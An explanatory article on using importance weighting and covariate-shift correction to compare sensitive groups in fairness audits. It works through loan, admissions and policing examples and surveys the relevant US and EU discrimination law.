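# Kernel mean matching and covariate-shift correction for rebalancing data across sensitive groups before a fairness audit

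## Why groups must be made comparable before an audit

A fairness audit tests whether a decision system treats groups of people differently, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. The system is often a classifier, a program that uses a description of a person to sort them into one of two classes, such as lend or refuse. Auditors often cannot see the program's code or a full list of its inputs.

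The auditor has a table with one row per person. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2019), in *Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers*, write a row as $((x_i, s_i), y_i)$. Here $s_i$ is the sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, across which the audit compares people, and $y_i$ is the classifier's decision about person $i$. The auditing features, $x_i$, are the facts on which the people being compared should be similar, such as credit history. They may differ from the classifier's inputs, since the auditor may lack some of those and may leave out others on purpose. The row does not record outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid, so it can support an audit of the classifier's decisions but not of its errors.

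The easiest disparity to calculate is the raw gap, the rate of some decision in one group minus its rate in the other. Raw rates have legal standing in some places. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Under that law, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted a rule requiring the audit to calculate a selection rate for each race/ethnicity and sex category (DCWP, 2023). A selection rate alone does not account for differences in experience, or anything else, between applicants in those categories.

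### What the raw gap mixes together

A raw gap between groups can arise because the classifier decides differently about people who are alike in the auditing features. It can also arise when the classifier treats such people identically, if the groups contain different proportions of each kind of person. Often both causes are present, and an auditor can't tell from the raw gap alone how much of it is due to each.

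Gitiaux and Rangwala ran into this problem with COMPAS, a widely used score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In records on about 7,000 people from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS put 14% of African-American defendants and 5% of the others in its high-risk class. The African-American defendants had an average of 4.4 prior felonies, compared with 2.5 for the others. They write that it is unclear from these figures alone whether the gap comes from differences in features, such as prior felonies, or from how the classifier treats the groups.

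Mortgage lending gives a sense of how much can hang on this. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied nearly 9 million American applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones, a gap of about 9 points before rounding. The Black applicants also had credit scores some 40 points lower on average, and carried more debt relative to their incomes. When the authors compared applicants who had the same recommendation from automated underwriting software, the gap shrank to 4.3 points. When they also held credit score, debt, income, loan size and lender fixed, it shrank to 2. (They did this by regression, not by weighting, but the purpose is the same.)

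The underwriting software cannot take race, or a stand-in for race such as neighbourhood, as an input, yet lenders who followed its recommendations exactly would still have produced a gap of about 9 points. A program that never receives the sensitive attribute can therefore still produce a large raw gap. The gap that remains after such a comparison is not always small. An earlier study of the same kind, by Munnell and co-authors, found that about 8 points remained in the early 1990s.

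The other 7 points may still reflect discrimination. Bhutta and colleagues note that the differences in credit risk may themselves come from discrimination elsewhere, such as in hiring, or from its effects across generations. They set out to measure only what lenders add, and an auditor who compares only similar people across groups is measuring something equally narrow.

### A loan example

Suppose a model decides on loans for two groups, A and B, with 100 applicants in each. The audit uses only one feature, the applicant's credit record, which is either clean or marked.

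| Credit record | A: applicants | A: refusals | B: applicants | B: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 | 8 (20%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Marked | 60 | 30 (50%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 38 (38%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The bottom row shows a raw gap of 20 points in refusal rates (38% for A and 18% for B). The model refuses applicants with marked records at the same rate in both groups. Among applicants with clean records, it refuses A applicants twice as often as B applicants, a difference of 10 points. The raw gap is twice that difference because A has three times as many marked records as B and the model refuses marked records often.

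To take the mix of records out of the comparison, the auditor works out what A's refusal rate would have been if A's records had been mixed like B's, with the model treating each sort of A applicant exactly as it does now. B's mix (80% clean, 20% marked) is then the target distribution. Clean records make up 40% of A and 80% of the target, so each clean-record applicant in A counts as $0.8/0.4 = 2$ people. Marked records make up 60% of A and 20% of the target, so each marked-record applicant counts as $0.2/0.6 = 1/3$ of a person. The weighted group still adds up to 100:

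$$40 \times 2 + 60 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 80 + 20 = 100$$

and its refusals add up to

$$8 \times 2 + 30 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 16 + 10 = 26.$$

Group A's weighted refusal rate is 26%. Group B's stays at 18% because B already has the target mix. The corrected gap, the difference left after weighting makes the groups' auditing features alike, is 8 points.

Both parts of the original 20-point gap can be calculated from the table. The 8 points that remain are the 10-point difference among people with clean records, multiplied by the 80% of people who have one. The 12 points that disappeared come from A's share of marked records, which is 40 points higher than B's. In A, a marked record raises the refusal rate by 30 points, from 20% to 50%, so the higher share adds $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$.

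*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) has a general formula for this kind of split. Adapted to refusals, the unexplained difference is $d_u = d - d_e$, where $d$ is the raw gap and the explained part is

$$d_e = \sum_i p^\star(z^i)\,\big(p(z^i \mid A) - p(z^i \mid B)\big).$$

The sum runs over the kinds of record $z^i$, and $p^\star(z^i)$ is the refusal rate that the analyst considers proper for that kind. Weighting A to B's mix is equivalent to using A's refusal rates as $p^\star$, which gives 12 points explained and 8 unexplained. With B's refusal rates instead, the explained part is $0.4 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.16$, or 16 points, which leaves 4 unexplained. The 8 points are therefore the unequal treatment that A's applicants would meet if they had B's mix of records, and not the only possible measure of unequal treatment in the table.

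The survey describes measures of this family as counting only the unexplained remainder as discrimination. The arithmetic does not establish that the remainder is discrimination, because the table does not show why the model refuses more clean-record applicants in A. The model might use group membership as an input, or it might use something the auditor has not recorded, such as length of employment, that differs between clean-record applicants in the two groups.

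### Covariate shift and importance weights

The weights 2 and 1/3 are importance weights, which auditors borrowed from work on models whose training data do not resemble the people the models will be used on. Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, give the example of a model for diagnosing breast cancer. Its training data come from a screening programme attended mostly by middle-aged women who have probably been screened in the past three years. The sample is therefore older than the general population and contains very few women with the disease.

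If the new population may differ from the sample in every respect, the sample holds no usable information about it. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that only the distribution of features changes, from $\Pr(x)$ in the sample to $\Pr'(x)$ in the target, while $\Pr(y \mid x)$, the probability of the true outcome given the features, stays the same. (Here $y$ is the true outcome; in the auditor's table it was the model's decision.) This situation is called covariate shift, since statisticians call features "covariates". Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) credit the idea to Shimodaira (2000) in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the breast-cancer sample does not quite fit the assumption, because it differs from the target both in the women's ages and in how often disease occurs among women with given features. Weights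 that depend on age can correct only the difference in ages.

Where covariate shift does hold, the remedy is one line of algebra. Let $g(x)$ be the average, among people with features $x$, of whatever is of interest: the model's error, or its refusal rate. Then

$$\sum_x \Pr{}'(x)\,g(x) \;=\; \sum_x \Pr(x)\,\frac{\Pr'(x)}{\Pr(x)}\,g(x).$$

The left side is the average over the target, and the right side is an average over the sample in which each person has the weight $\beta(x) = \Pr'(x)/\Pr(x)$. This weight is larger for kinds of people who are underrepresented in the sample relative to the target, and smaller for those who are overrepresented. The identity requires $\Pr(x)$ to be above zero wherever $\Pr'(x)$ is, because weighting cannot make up for people who are missing altogether. Sugiyama and colleagues call the ratio the "importance", after importance sampling, an older technique for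 estimating averages under one distribution using draws from another.

In an audit, group A corresponds to the training sample and group B to the new population. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift between subgroups as a difference in the distribution of features when the probability of the outcome given those features is the same. In the loan example, A and B would have different shares of clean records, but applicants with clean records would be equally likely to repay in both groups.

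Unlike training, an audit averages the model's decisions, which are already in the table, so the 26% figure is correct whether or not a clean record means the same thing in both groups. The covariate-shift assumption matters when interpreting the corrected gap of 8 points. If clean-record applicants repay equally often in A and B, their average risk cannot explain why the model refuses twice as many of them in A. If those in A default more often, the model's decisions may reflect a real difference in risk that the auditing feature is too coarse to show, and the corrected gap would then include that difference too.

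With one feature and two values, an auditor can read the shares off a table. With twenty features that is hopeless, because hardly any two people share a row, and the ratio has to come from somewhere else. One route goes through the probability of group membership. Gitiaux and Rangwala start from the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\Pr[S \neq s \mid x]}{\Pr[S = s \mid x]},$$

the odds that a person with features $x$ belongs to the *other* group. In the loan example there are 120 clean records, 80 of them in B and 40 in A, so the odds are 2. There are 80 marked records, 20 in B and 60 in A, so the odds are 1/3. The agreement is exact because the groups are the same size. With unequal groups every weight comes out too large or too small by the same factor, and dividing by the total weight removes it.

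Labour economists have used a version of this reweighting to study pay since the 1990s. *Decomposition of gender wage inequalities through calibration* describes the method of DiNardo and co-authors (1996), which weights women so that their characteristics are distributed like men's. The method divides each probability of belonging to a group by that group's overall share, which corrects for unequal group sizes. Huang and colleagues introduced kernel mean matching, which finds the weights directly without estimating these probabilities.

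### Three uses of the same mathematics

The formula for $\beta(x)$ works with any two distributions, and people use it for three separate purposes. These are easy to confuse because the code for them can look nearly identical.

In the loan example, the task is to weight the auditor's sample, which is also the main subject of what follows. Weighting changes how much each of the 200 applicants counts in the audit, while the model and its decisions stay the same.

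Weighting a model's training data produces a different model, which makes different decisions and may miss more cases in one group. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in simulations with weights that balance groups against outcomes.

Weighting can also make a sample represent the population in which the model is deployed. Statisticians call the general problem transportability. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) covers the case where the analyst has only summary figures for the target population and chooses weights that make the sample's figures match them. If the 100 applicants in group A all came from one branch of the bank, and 70% of A's applicants across the whole bank have clean records, with B as before, the weights for A are $0.7/0.4 = 1.75$ and $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$.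 A's refusal rate becomes $8 \times 1.75 + 30 \times 0.5 = 29$ per cent, and the gap becomes 11 points. This gap describes the right population, but it is still a raw gap. A has more marked records than B in that population, so the gap combines differences in treatment with differences in features, as the 20-point gap did. The corrected gap stays at 8 points because B's mix of records has not changed.

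Auditing a model on the wrong population can badly distort the result. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) examined a model trained on Californian data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The gap between the sexes in its predictions was 1 point among Californians. An auditor who queried the same model with people from another state would have misjudged that gap by about 13 points on average. Using people from any of six states, including Wyoming and Utah, the auditor would have reached the wrong verdict under the paper's tolerance of 20 points.

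In principle, an auditor with data from another state could use weights to recover the gap between men and women in California. A fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so the weights would have to match the distribution of all those inputs to California's, separately for men and for women. The other state would also need to have every kind of person that California has. But the auditor would need to know California's distribution, and companies tend not to share that information. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose an alternative to weighting, in which the company runs the model on its own data and gives the auditor a synthetic or deliberately noisy copy of the results.

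## Choosing which features to match on

In the loan example, matching groups A and B on credit record reduced the gap in refusal rates from 20 points to 8. Matching on another feature would have produced a different gap, with a different meaning, from the same 200 decisions. By matching on credit record, the auditor accepts it as a reason for the model to treat people differently. If the auditor leaves it out, any difference in refusals that comes from credit records counts as part of the disparity.

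Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, give the example of a woman who says that a consulting firm treats her worse than the men in her position. Since she compares herself only with those men, she implicitly permits the firm to treat other positions differently, for instance by paying senior staff more. They call equality within such a comparison conditional parity. In an audit it holds if

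$$\Pr(y \mid S = A,\, x) = \Pr(y \mid S = B,\, x)$$

for every value of the auditing features $x$, where $y$ is the model's decision. With no features at all, the condition is simply that the raw rates are equal.

The choice of features to match on can reverse an audit's finding. In 1973 the graduate division of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, though, there was a small bias in favour of women, who tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates.

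### When the corrected gap must be zero

A blind model does not take the sensitive attribute as an input. If a blind model's decision depends only on the auditing features, and the auditor matches the groups exactly on those features, then the corrected gap is zero however the model uses those features.

The proof is short. Let $r_A(x)$ and $r_B(x)$ be the refusal rates among people with features $x$ in each group, and let $p_B(x)$ be the share of group B with those features. Weighting A to B's mix gives a corrected gap of

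$$\sum_x p_B(x)\,r_A(x) - \sum_x p_B(x)\,r_B(x) = \sum_x p_B(x)\,\big(r_A(x) - r_B(x)\big).$$

If the decision is a function $f(x)$, equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan, then $r_A(x)$ and $r_B(x)$ both equal $f(x)$, so every term in the sum is zero.

The proof holds for any $f$. If 90% of group A and 10% of group B live in one postcode, and a model refuses everyone who lives there and nobody else, the raw gap in refusal rates is 80 percentage points. If the auditor matches on postcode, the corrected gap is zero.

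American lenders and federal loan insurers once used a borrower's neighbourhood to discriminate by race, a practice known as redlining. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) point out in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that an analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would have found no racial discrimination. A feature that stands in for the sensitive attribute in this way is a proxy. Ritov and colleagues call conditional parity "vacuous" when the features include proxies.

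The same thing can happen in the loan example. Change one number, so that the model refuses 10% of clean-record applicants in both groups. Group A then has 4 refusals among its 40 clean records and 30 among its 60 marked ones, or 34 in all. B still has 18, so the raw gap is 16 points. After weighting, A's refusals come to

$$4 \times 2 + 30 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 8 + 10 = 18,$$

and the corrected gap is 0. (Strictly, a model that refuses 10% of people with the same record must be using chance or some further input. The result still holds because the formula needs only the refusal *rates* to be equal at each value of $x$.)

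If the matching is exact and the corrected gap is too large to be due to chance, the model's decisions must depend on something outside $x$ that differs between the groups.

A blind model can also pick up a proxy without anyone intending it. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, simulated 10,000 men and 10,000 women applying to two university programmes. In one version, the university admitted men with test scores above 65 and women with scores above 75, whichever programme they chose. They then trained a decision tree on the old decisions, using programme and test score but not gender. Where the choice of programme was closely tied to gender, the tree used programme as a proxy for gender and reproduced the bias. Because the tree's decisions depended only on programme and test score, an audit that matched men and women on both would have found a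 corrected gap of zero.

They conclude that equal rates for men and women within each programme are not enough. The rate for each programme must also be what it would have been without the bias. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* gives a general version of this second condition, in which predictions may differ between groups of people only as far as their other characteristics justify. According to the survey, it is very hard to work out how large a difference is justified. Matching does not help with this, because it only compares people with the same features.

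### Differences that a feature can explain

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders nevertheless argue convincingly for taking features into account. In the Adult dataset, a standard set of American income records, women work an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. A model that had to predict the same average income for both would assign men less than women for the same hours. Žliobaitė et al. call this reverse discrimination, and argue that only the part of a gap that legitimate features cannot explain is "bad" discrimination.

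Their worked example has 1,000 women and 1,000 men applying to the two programmes:

| Programme | Women: applicants | Women: admitted | Men: applicants | Men: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 15% | 200 | 25% |
| Computer science | 200 | 35% | 800 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 19% | 1,000 | 41% |

The raw gap between men's and women's admission rates is 22 points. Working out how much of it the choice of programme explains requires the admission rate that each programme would have had without bias. This is taken as the midpoint of the two groups' rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates the university would have admitted 24% of women and 36% of men, so the choice of programme explains 12 of the 22 points and leaves 10 unexplained.

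Using the midpoint means assuming that men and women within a programme are equally able, and that the bias helps about as many men as it harms women. Using each programme's overall admission rate would be simpler, but it would make part of the bias against women look like a legitimate difference between programmes. Medicine's overall rate is 17%, which is low because most of its applicants were women, whom the university had marked down.

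In the loan example, the midpoint refusal rate is 15% for clean records and 50% for marked ones. The explained part is $0.4 \times (0.50 - 0.15) = 0.14$, or 14 points, which leaves 6 points unexplained. This falls between the 8 points left when A's refusal rates are the standard and the 4 left when B's are.

The auditor cannot determine from these calculations whether credit record *should* count as an explanation. In the Adult data, a feature called "relationship" explains much of the income gap between men and women, but two of its values are "husband" and "wife", so it largely records gender. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave such decisions to the law or to experts in the field, as does *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (Kamiran and Žliobaitė, 2013). A practical reason not to leave them to the company under audit is that a decision maker who can choose the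 legitimate features can game the test, as *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns.

They also assume that all the bad discrimination in the historical data comes from direct use of the sensitive attribute. This excludes cases where discrimination has already affected the explanatory feature.

### Features that discrimination has shaped

Suppose that people in A and B behave alike, and that A has more marked records only because the police patrol its neighbourhoods more heavily. Under the policing that B gets, 20 of A's 100 applicants would have marked records. Heavier policing gives marks to another 40. Those 40 extra marks account for the 12 points that matching on credit record removed from the raw gap. In this scenario the 12 points are the harm done by the record, and the corrected gap of 8 points leaves that harm out. (This assumes that, without their marks, the model would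 have refused these 40 people as often as A's other clean-record applicants.)

Matching on the record also makes the groups less alike in conduct. Before weighting, each group has 20 people who did something that earns a mark under light policing. They make up all 20 marked applicants in B, but only 20 of the 60 in A. Each marked applicant in A counts as a third of a person after weighting, so A then has fewer than 7 people with such conduct, while B still has 20. If the auditor could observe conduct and match on that instead, every weight would be 1, and the corrected gap would equal the raw gap of 20 points.

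In causal terms, the record is a mediator, because group membership affects the record through policing, and the record affects the decision. Adjusting for a mediator removes whatever part of the group's disadvantage passes through it. *BaBE* (Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi, 2024) describes two real features with this problem. One is the SAT, the American college admissions test. Black students are less likely than white students to pay to retake it, and retaking usually raises the score. The other is spending on health care, which many American health systems use to predict who needs help. Black patients spend less than equally ill white patients, partly because they have less money, so they are sicker on average than white patients with the same predicted need. According to Binkyte and colleagues, such a feature cannot serve as an explanation, although the choice of a university programme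 might.

Their remedy is to estimate the hidden feature that the record was meant to measure. The analyst must know from some other source how often people with each value of the hidden feature end up with each kind of record, separately for each group. In the policing scenario, that means knowing that police give marks to half of A's 80 well-behaved applicants and to none of B's. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that a marked applicant in A did something that would also have earned a mark in B:

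$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Few loan auditors will know how many marks are due to policing, so this is more useful for understanding the problem than for routinely correcting it.

A feature can differ between groups even when group membership did not cause the difference. Ritov and colleagues imagine an insurer that uses driving records to predict accidents. Bad drivers have worse records and are more likely to become disabled in a crash, so disabled drivers have worse records on average, even though disability did not cause them in this example. An auditor would have good reason to match on driving record here.

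Some causal objections go further. Ritov and colleagues cite a 1996 judgment under which the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex, with everything else the same. Often everything else could not have stayed the same. If a gay woman were a man, for example, either her sexual orientation or the gender she is attracted to would have to change. Jung and colleagues doubt that anyone can rigorously define the effect of race on a decision at all, and measure differences between groups instead.

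In pay-discrimination cases, this argument is about "tainted variables", which may themselves reflect discrimination. Suppose an employer's analyst compares men and women in the same job grade and finds equal pay. The employees reply that the employer assigns the grades and has been slower to promote women. If so, matching on grade would hide the discrimination that kept women in lower grades. But senior jobs usually deserve more pay, and an analysis without grades would treat all of that difference as bias. Whether to match on grade depends on how people came to be in their grades, which the auditor can investigate by auditing promotions separately, with grade as the decision under review. In the Berkeley case, by contrast, the applicants chose their departments themselves.

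Matching on a feature can be a mistake even if discrimination did not produce that feature. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule drastically limited how many Black employees were eligible, and the Court found that it had little to do with job performance. Jung and colleagues quote the legal scholar Ian Ayres, who observes that controlling for diplomas would probably have reduced the measured disparity, even though the diploma rule was what the Court had to judge. Even Žliobaitė and colleagues, who defend explanatory features, begin with a similar case. They report that a court found a large consultancy's use of criminal records to screen job candidates discriminatory because convictions were irrelevant to the screening.

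### Leaving out a legitimate feature

The opposite error is to leave out a feature that the model has good reason to use. Gitiaux and Rangwala suggest that an auditor of a loan model might exclude zip code because it correlates with race. But zip code can also reflect local property prices, which matter to a lender. If the auditor excludes it, a difference due to property prices will look like unequal treatment.

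Length of employment could play this part in the loan example. Suppose half of A's applicants and a quarter of B's started their current jobs within the past year, and these shares are the same for clean and marked records. Among people with clean records, the model refuses 40% of these recent starters and nobody else. Each group has 20 recent starters with clean records, so the model refuses 8 in each. A has 40 clean-record applicants and B has 80, so the refusal rates are 20% and 10%, as in the original table. Among people with marked records, the model refuses half, regardless of length of employment.

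An auditor who matches on credit record alone finds a corrected gap of 8 points, and could easily conclude that the model penalises membership of A. Matching on both features reduces the gap to zero. A's clean-record recent starters then have a weight of 1 and its other clean-record applicants a weight of 3, while its marked-record applicants still count for 20 people in total. A's weighted refusals are $8 \times 1 + 0 \times 3 + 10 = 18$, the same as B's.

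Matching on every available feature to guard against this can miss disparities between groups. Jung and colleagues show this for a regression that controls for everything, which they call a "kitchen sink" regression. Using data on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011, they simulated officers who decided whom to frisk (pat down for weapons) without using race. With all the controls included, the frisk rates for white, Black and Hispanic pedestrians were about the same, as expected from the zero-gap result. But among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. The simulated officers were relying on features that were related to race but did little to predict who had a weapon.

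An alternative, risk-adjusted regression, uses all the features, but only to estimate risk. The analyst first predicts the outcome that matters, here the chance of finding a weapon, from everything known about each person, including race. The analyst then compares frisk rates for people in different groups who have the same predicted risk. A feature such as "furtive movements" can then justify a difference in frisk rates only to the extent that it predicts weapons.

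On the real New York stops, the choice of controls changed the answer a good deal:

| What the comparison holds fixed | Odds of a frisk, relative to white pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 |
| Risk of carrying a weapon | about 2 |

The risk-adjusted disparity is larger than the raw one because the white pedestrians whom police stopped were more likely to be carrying weapons (2.7%) than the Black (1.5%) or Hispanic (1.7%) pedestrians they stopped.

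For a lender, the equivalent would be to match applicants on their estimated risk of default. This requires repayment records, which the auditor's table doesn't have and which exist only for loans the lender granted. If loan officers also know things that aren't in the files, the estimates can be wrong for the applicants they refused. Jung and colleagues tested their result against a hypothetical hidden factor that could up to triple the odds of both being frisked and having a weapon found, and the disparities remained.

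The method also assumes that risk is the only legitimate reason for a decision. If police may have good reasons to apply different standards in different places, the comparison should account for location too. Adding location reduced the Hispanic figure from 1.9 to 1.6 and left the Black figure at 2.0. Risk adjustment is the most convincing of these approaches when a decision has one clear purpose and good outcome records, but the auditor still has to decide which other reasons are legitimate.

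### Different treatment and unequal effect in law

American law has two main doctrines of discrimination, and each calls for matching on different features. Disparate treatment covers intentional discrimination, while disparate impact covers practices that harm a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

For a claim of different treatment, the auditor would naturally match on everything the decision maker could properly have considered, leaving out obvious proxies for group membership. A gap that remains suggests that group membership influenced the decision. The auditor should be careful about which features count as proper, because someone who means to discriminate can do it through a neutral-looking rule, as in redlining. For a claim of unequal effect, the auditor should match only on features whose use has already been justified, or on risk, and should leave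 out the practice in dispute. For example, if the complaint is that a bank relies on credit records inflated by policing, matching on credit record assumes that the bank is right to rely on them.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the regulation had referred since 1977 to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the test and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, as the bureau's page *12 CFR Part 1002* records. The rule took effect on July 21. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it was unclear whether courts would agree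 with the bureau's reading.

Courts will now have to decide whether the changes stand. The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued to overturn them on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Federal Trade Commission had meanwhile stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

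States may go the other way. New Jersey has its own new disparate-impact rule, which a lenders' association has asked a federal court to strike down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The CFPB's rule also covers only credit. Jung and colleagues trace disparate impact in employment and housing to separate statutes, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fair Housing Act of 1968. A lender would be taking a risk by auditing only for different treatment while these cases are open, even if that might satisfy the CFPB's present position.

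European Union law makes a similar distinction. Under Directives 2000/43/EC and 2000/78/EC, as the survey on indirect discrimination describes them, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation, on a protected ground. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The survey's example is a club that accepts only a driving licence as identification, which shuts out people who can't drive because of poor sight. The directives allow such a rule if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For direct discrimination, choosing the auditing features means deciding who is in a "comparable situation". For indirect discrimination, the auditor should again leave out the feature used by the rule whose justification is in question.

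### Sorting the features and reporting the gaps

No single set of features suits every claim, so the auditor should choose which features to match on before calculating any corrected gap. That way, the results can't influence the choice. People outside the company, including lawyers and experts in the field, should take part, and the auditor should write down the reason for including or excluding each feature.

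- **Legitimate** features help to predict the outcome that the decision is about, and there is no good evidence that discrimination produced the difference between the groups.
- **Tainted** features owe much of the difference between groups to discrimination, or serve mainly as proxies for the sensitive attribute. A job grade belongs here if the employer has promoted women more slowly than equally good men.
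- **Disputed** features are those on which the evidence is incomplete or informed people disagree. Zip code in lending is often one, because it reflects both property prices and race.

The auditor then calculates the gap without matching, after matching on the legitimate features, and after matching on both the legitimate and disputed features. Also matching on the tainted features shows how much of the gap they could hide, but a small gap in that case is not evidence of fairness.

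In the loan example, suppose that length of employment is legitimate and credit record is disputed, because nobody knows how many of A's marks are due to policing. To match on employment alone, the auditor gives A's 50 recent starters a weight of 0.5 and its other 50 applicants a weight of 1.5. The model refused 23 of the recent starters and 15 of the others, so the weighted refusals are $23 \times 0.5 + 15 \times 1.5 = 34$. Matching on each possible set gives:

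| Features matched | A's refusal rate | B's refusal rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 18% | 20 points |
| Employment | 34% | 18% | 16 points |
| Credit record | 26% | 18% | 8 points |
| Employment and credit record | 18% | 18% | 0 points |

The last row shows no sign that the model treats A's applicants differently from B's applicants with the same employment and credit record. The 16 points in the second row are the relevant figure for a claim of unequal effect, and the bank would have to defend them by justifying its use of credit records.

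In the table, the effect of adding a feature depends on which features the auditor has already matched on. Adding employment reduces the gap by 4 points if the auditor has not matched on credit record, and by 8 if the auditor has. This is because the model uses employment only for applicants with clean records, and matching on credit record doubles the weight of those applicants in A. A statement such as "employment explains 4 points of the gap" is therefore incomplete unless the auditor also says which other features were already matched.

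## Checking that the groups overlap and were sampled alike

Once the auditor has chosen the features, the corrected gap is meaningful only under four further conditions. Both groups must include people with the same features. Each feature must mean the same thing in both groups. The records must put people in the right group. The features must account for any difference between the groups in how people came into the sample. Comparing error rates also requires the features to predict the true outcome in the same way in both groups. Weighting software will usually produce an answer even when all of these conditions fail, so the auditor has to check them separately.

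### Records that occur in only one group

The first condition is common support, meaning that every feature value under comparison occurs in both groups. It is also the first formal assumption of Gitiaux and Rangwala's auditing method, which requires $\Pr[S \mid X = x] > 0$ for all $x$, so that a person with any given features could belong to either group.

In the loan example, suppose that 10 of the 60 applicants in A with marks got them from a moneylender who lends only in A's neighbourhood, and that nobody in B has such a mark. The model refuses 5 of these 10 applicants and 25 of the other 50, so the totals are the same as before.

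| Credit record | A: applicants | B: applicants | Weight on A to match B | Weight on B to match A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 | 80 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Other mark | 50 | 20 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Moneylender's mark | 10 | 0 | 0 | none possible |

Weighting A to B's mix gives A $8 \times 2 + 25 \times 0.4 + 5 \times 0 = 26$ refusals, and the corrected gap is still 8 points. The raw gap would rise from 20 points to 25 if the model refused all ten of the moneylender's customers, and fall to 15 if it refused none of them. The corrected gap would be 8 points either way, because those ten people have a weight of zero.

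The figure of 8 points correctly measures how A's applicants would fare with B's mix of records. But this audit would miss that a model refusing everyone with the moneylender's mark is using a near-perfect proxy for membership in A, much as redlining did.

Weighting B to A's mix is impossible, so the auditor can only work out a range. If the model would refuse a share $q$ of B applicants with the moneylender's mark, B's refusal rate under A's mix is

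$$0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times q = 0.29 + 0.1q.$$

A's rate is 38%, so the gap is between −1 and 9 points. It equals the 4 points given in the first section only if $q$ is 50%, and nothing in the data supports that assumption.

An empty cell can also occur by chance. If 2% of all potential applicants in B had the moneylender's mark, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about 13% of the time. Collecting more data would fix that, but it would not help if the moneylender has no customers in B.

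### Trimming

A common response is trimming, or dropping people who have few or no counterparts in the other group. When there are many features, analysts usually trim on the estimated probability of group membership. For example, they might keep only people whose estimated probability of belonging to A is between 10% and 90%.

Dropping the moneylender's ten customers from A makes it possible to weight B to match the rest of A. The model refuses 33 of A's remaining 90 applicants, or 36.7%. B's refusal rate, weighted to the mix of those 90, is 32.2%, which leaves a gap of 4.4 points. The audit now covers only those 90 of A's applicants.

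In medicine, leaving out people who fall outside the overlap can be harmless. *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (2017) gives the example of a breast-cancer chemotherapy that doctors never give to patients with stage I disease, so researchers study only stages II to IV. Little is lost, because nobody was considering the treatment for the excluded patients. In a fairness audit, however, the people left out may be the ones with the strongest complaint. In simulations in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025), the trimmed estimate moved further from the whole population's figure as the region without overlap grew.

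Ñopo (2008), in *Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps*, keeps these people in the analysis by dividing a pay gap into four parts, two for people inside the common support and two for people outside it. In the loan example, the 20-point raw gap splits into 8 points from unequal treatment inside the common support, 10.7 points from different mixes of records there, 1.3 points from A's ten unmatched applicants, and nothing from B, which has no unmatched applicants. If the model refused all ten, the 1.3 points would become 6.3. An auditor who trims should report the unmatched applicants' contribution to the gap, along with the number of people dropped and their refusal rate.

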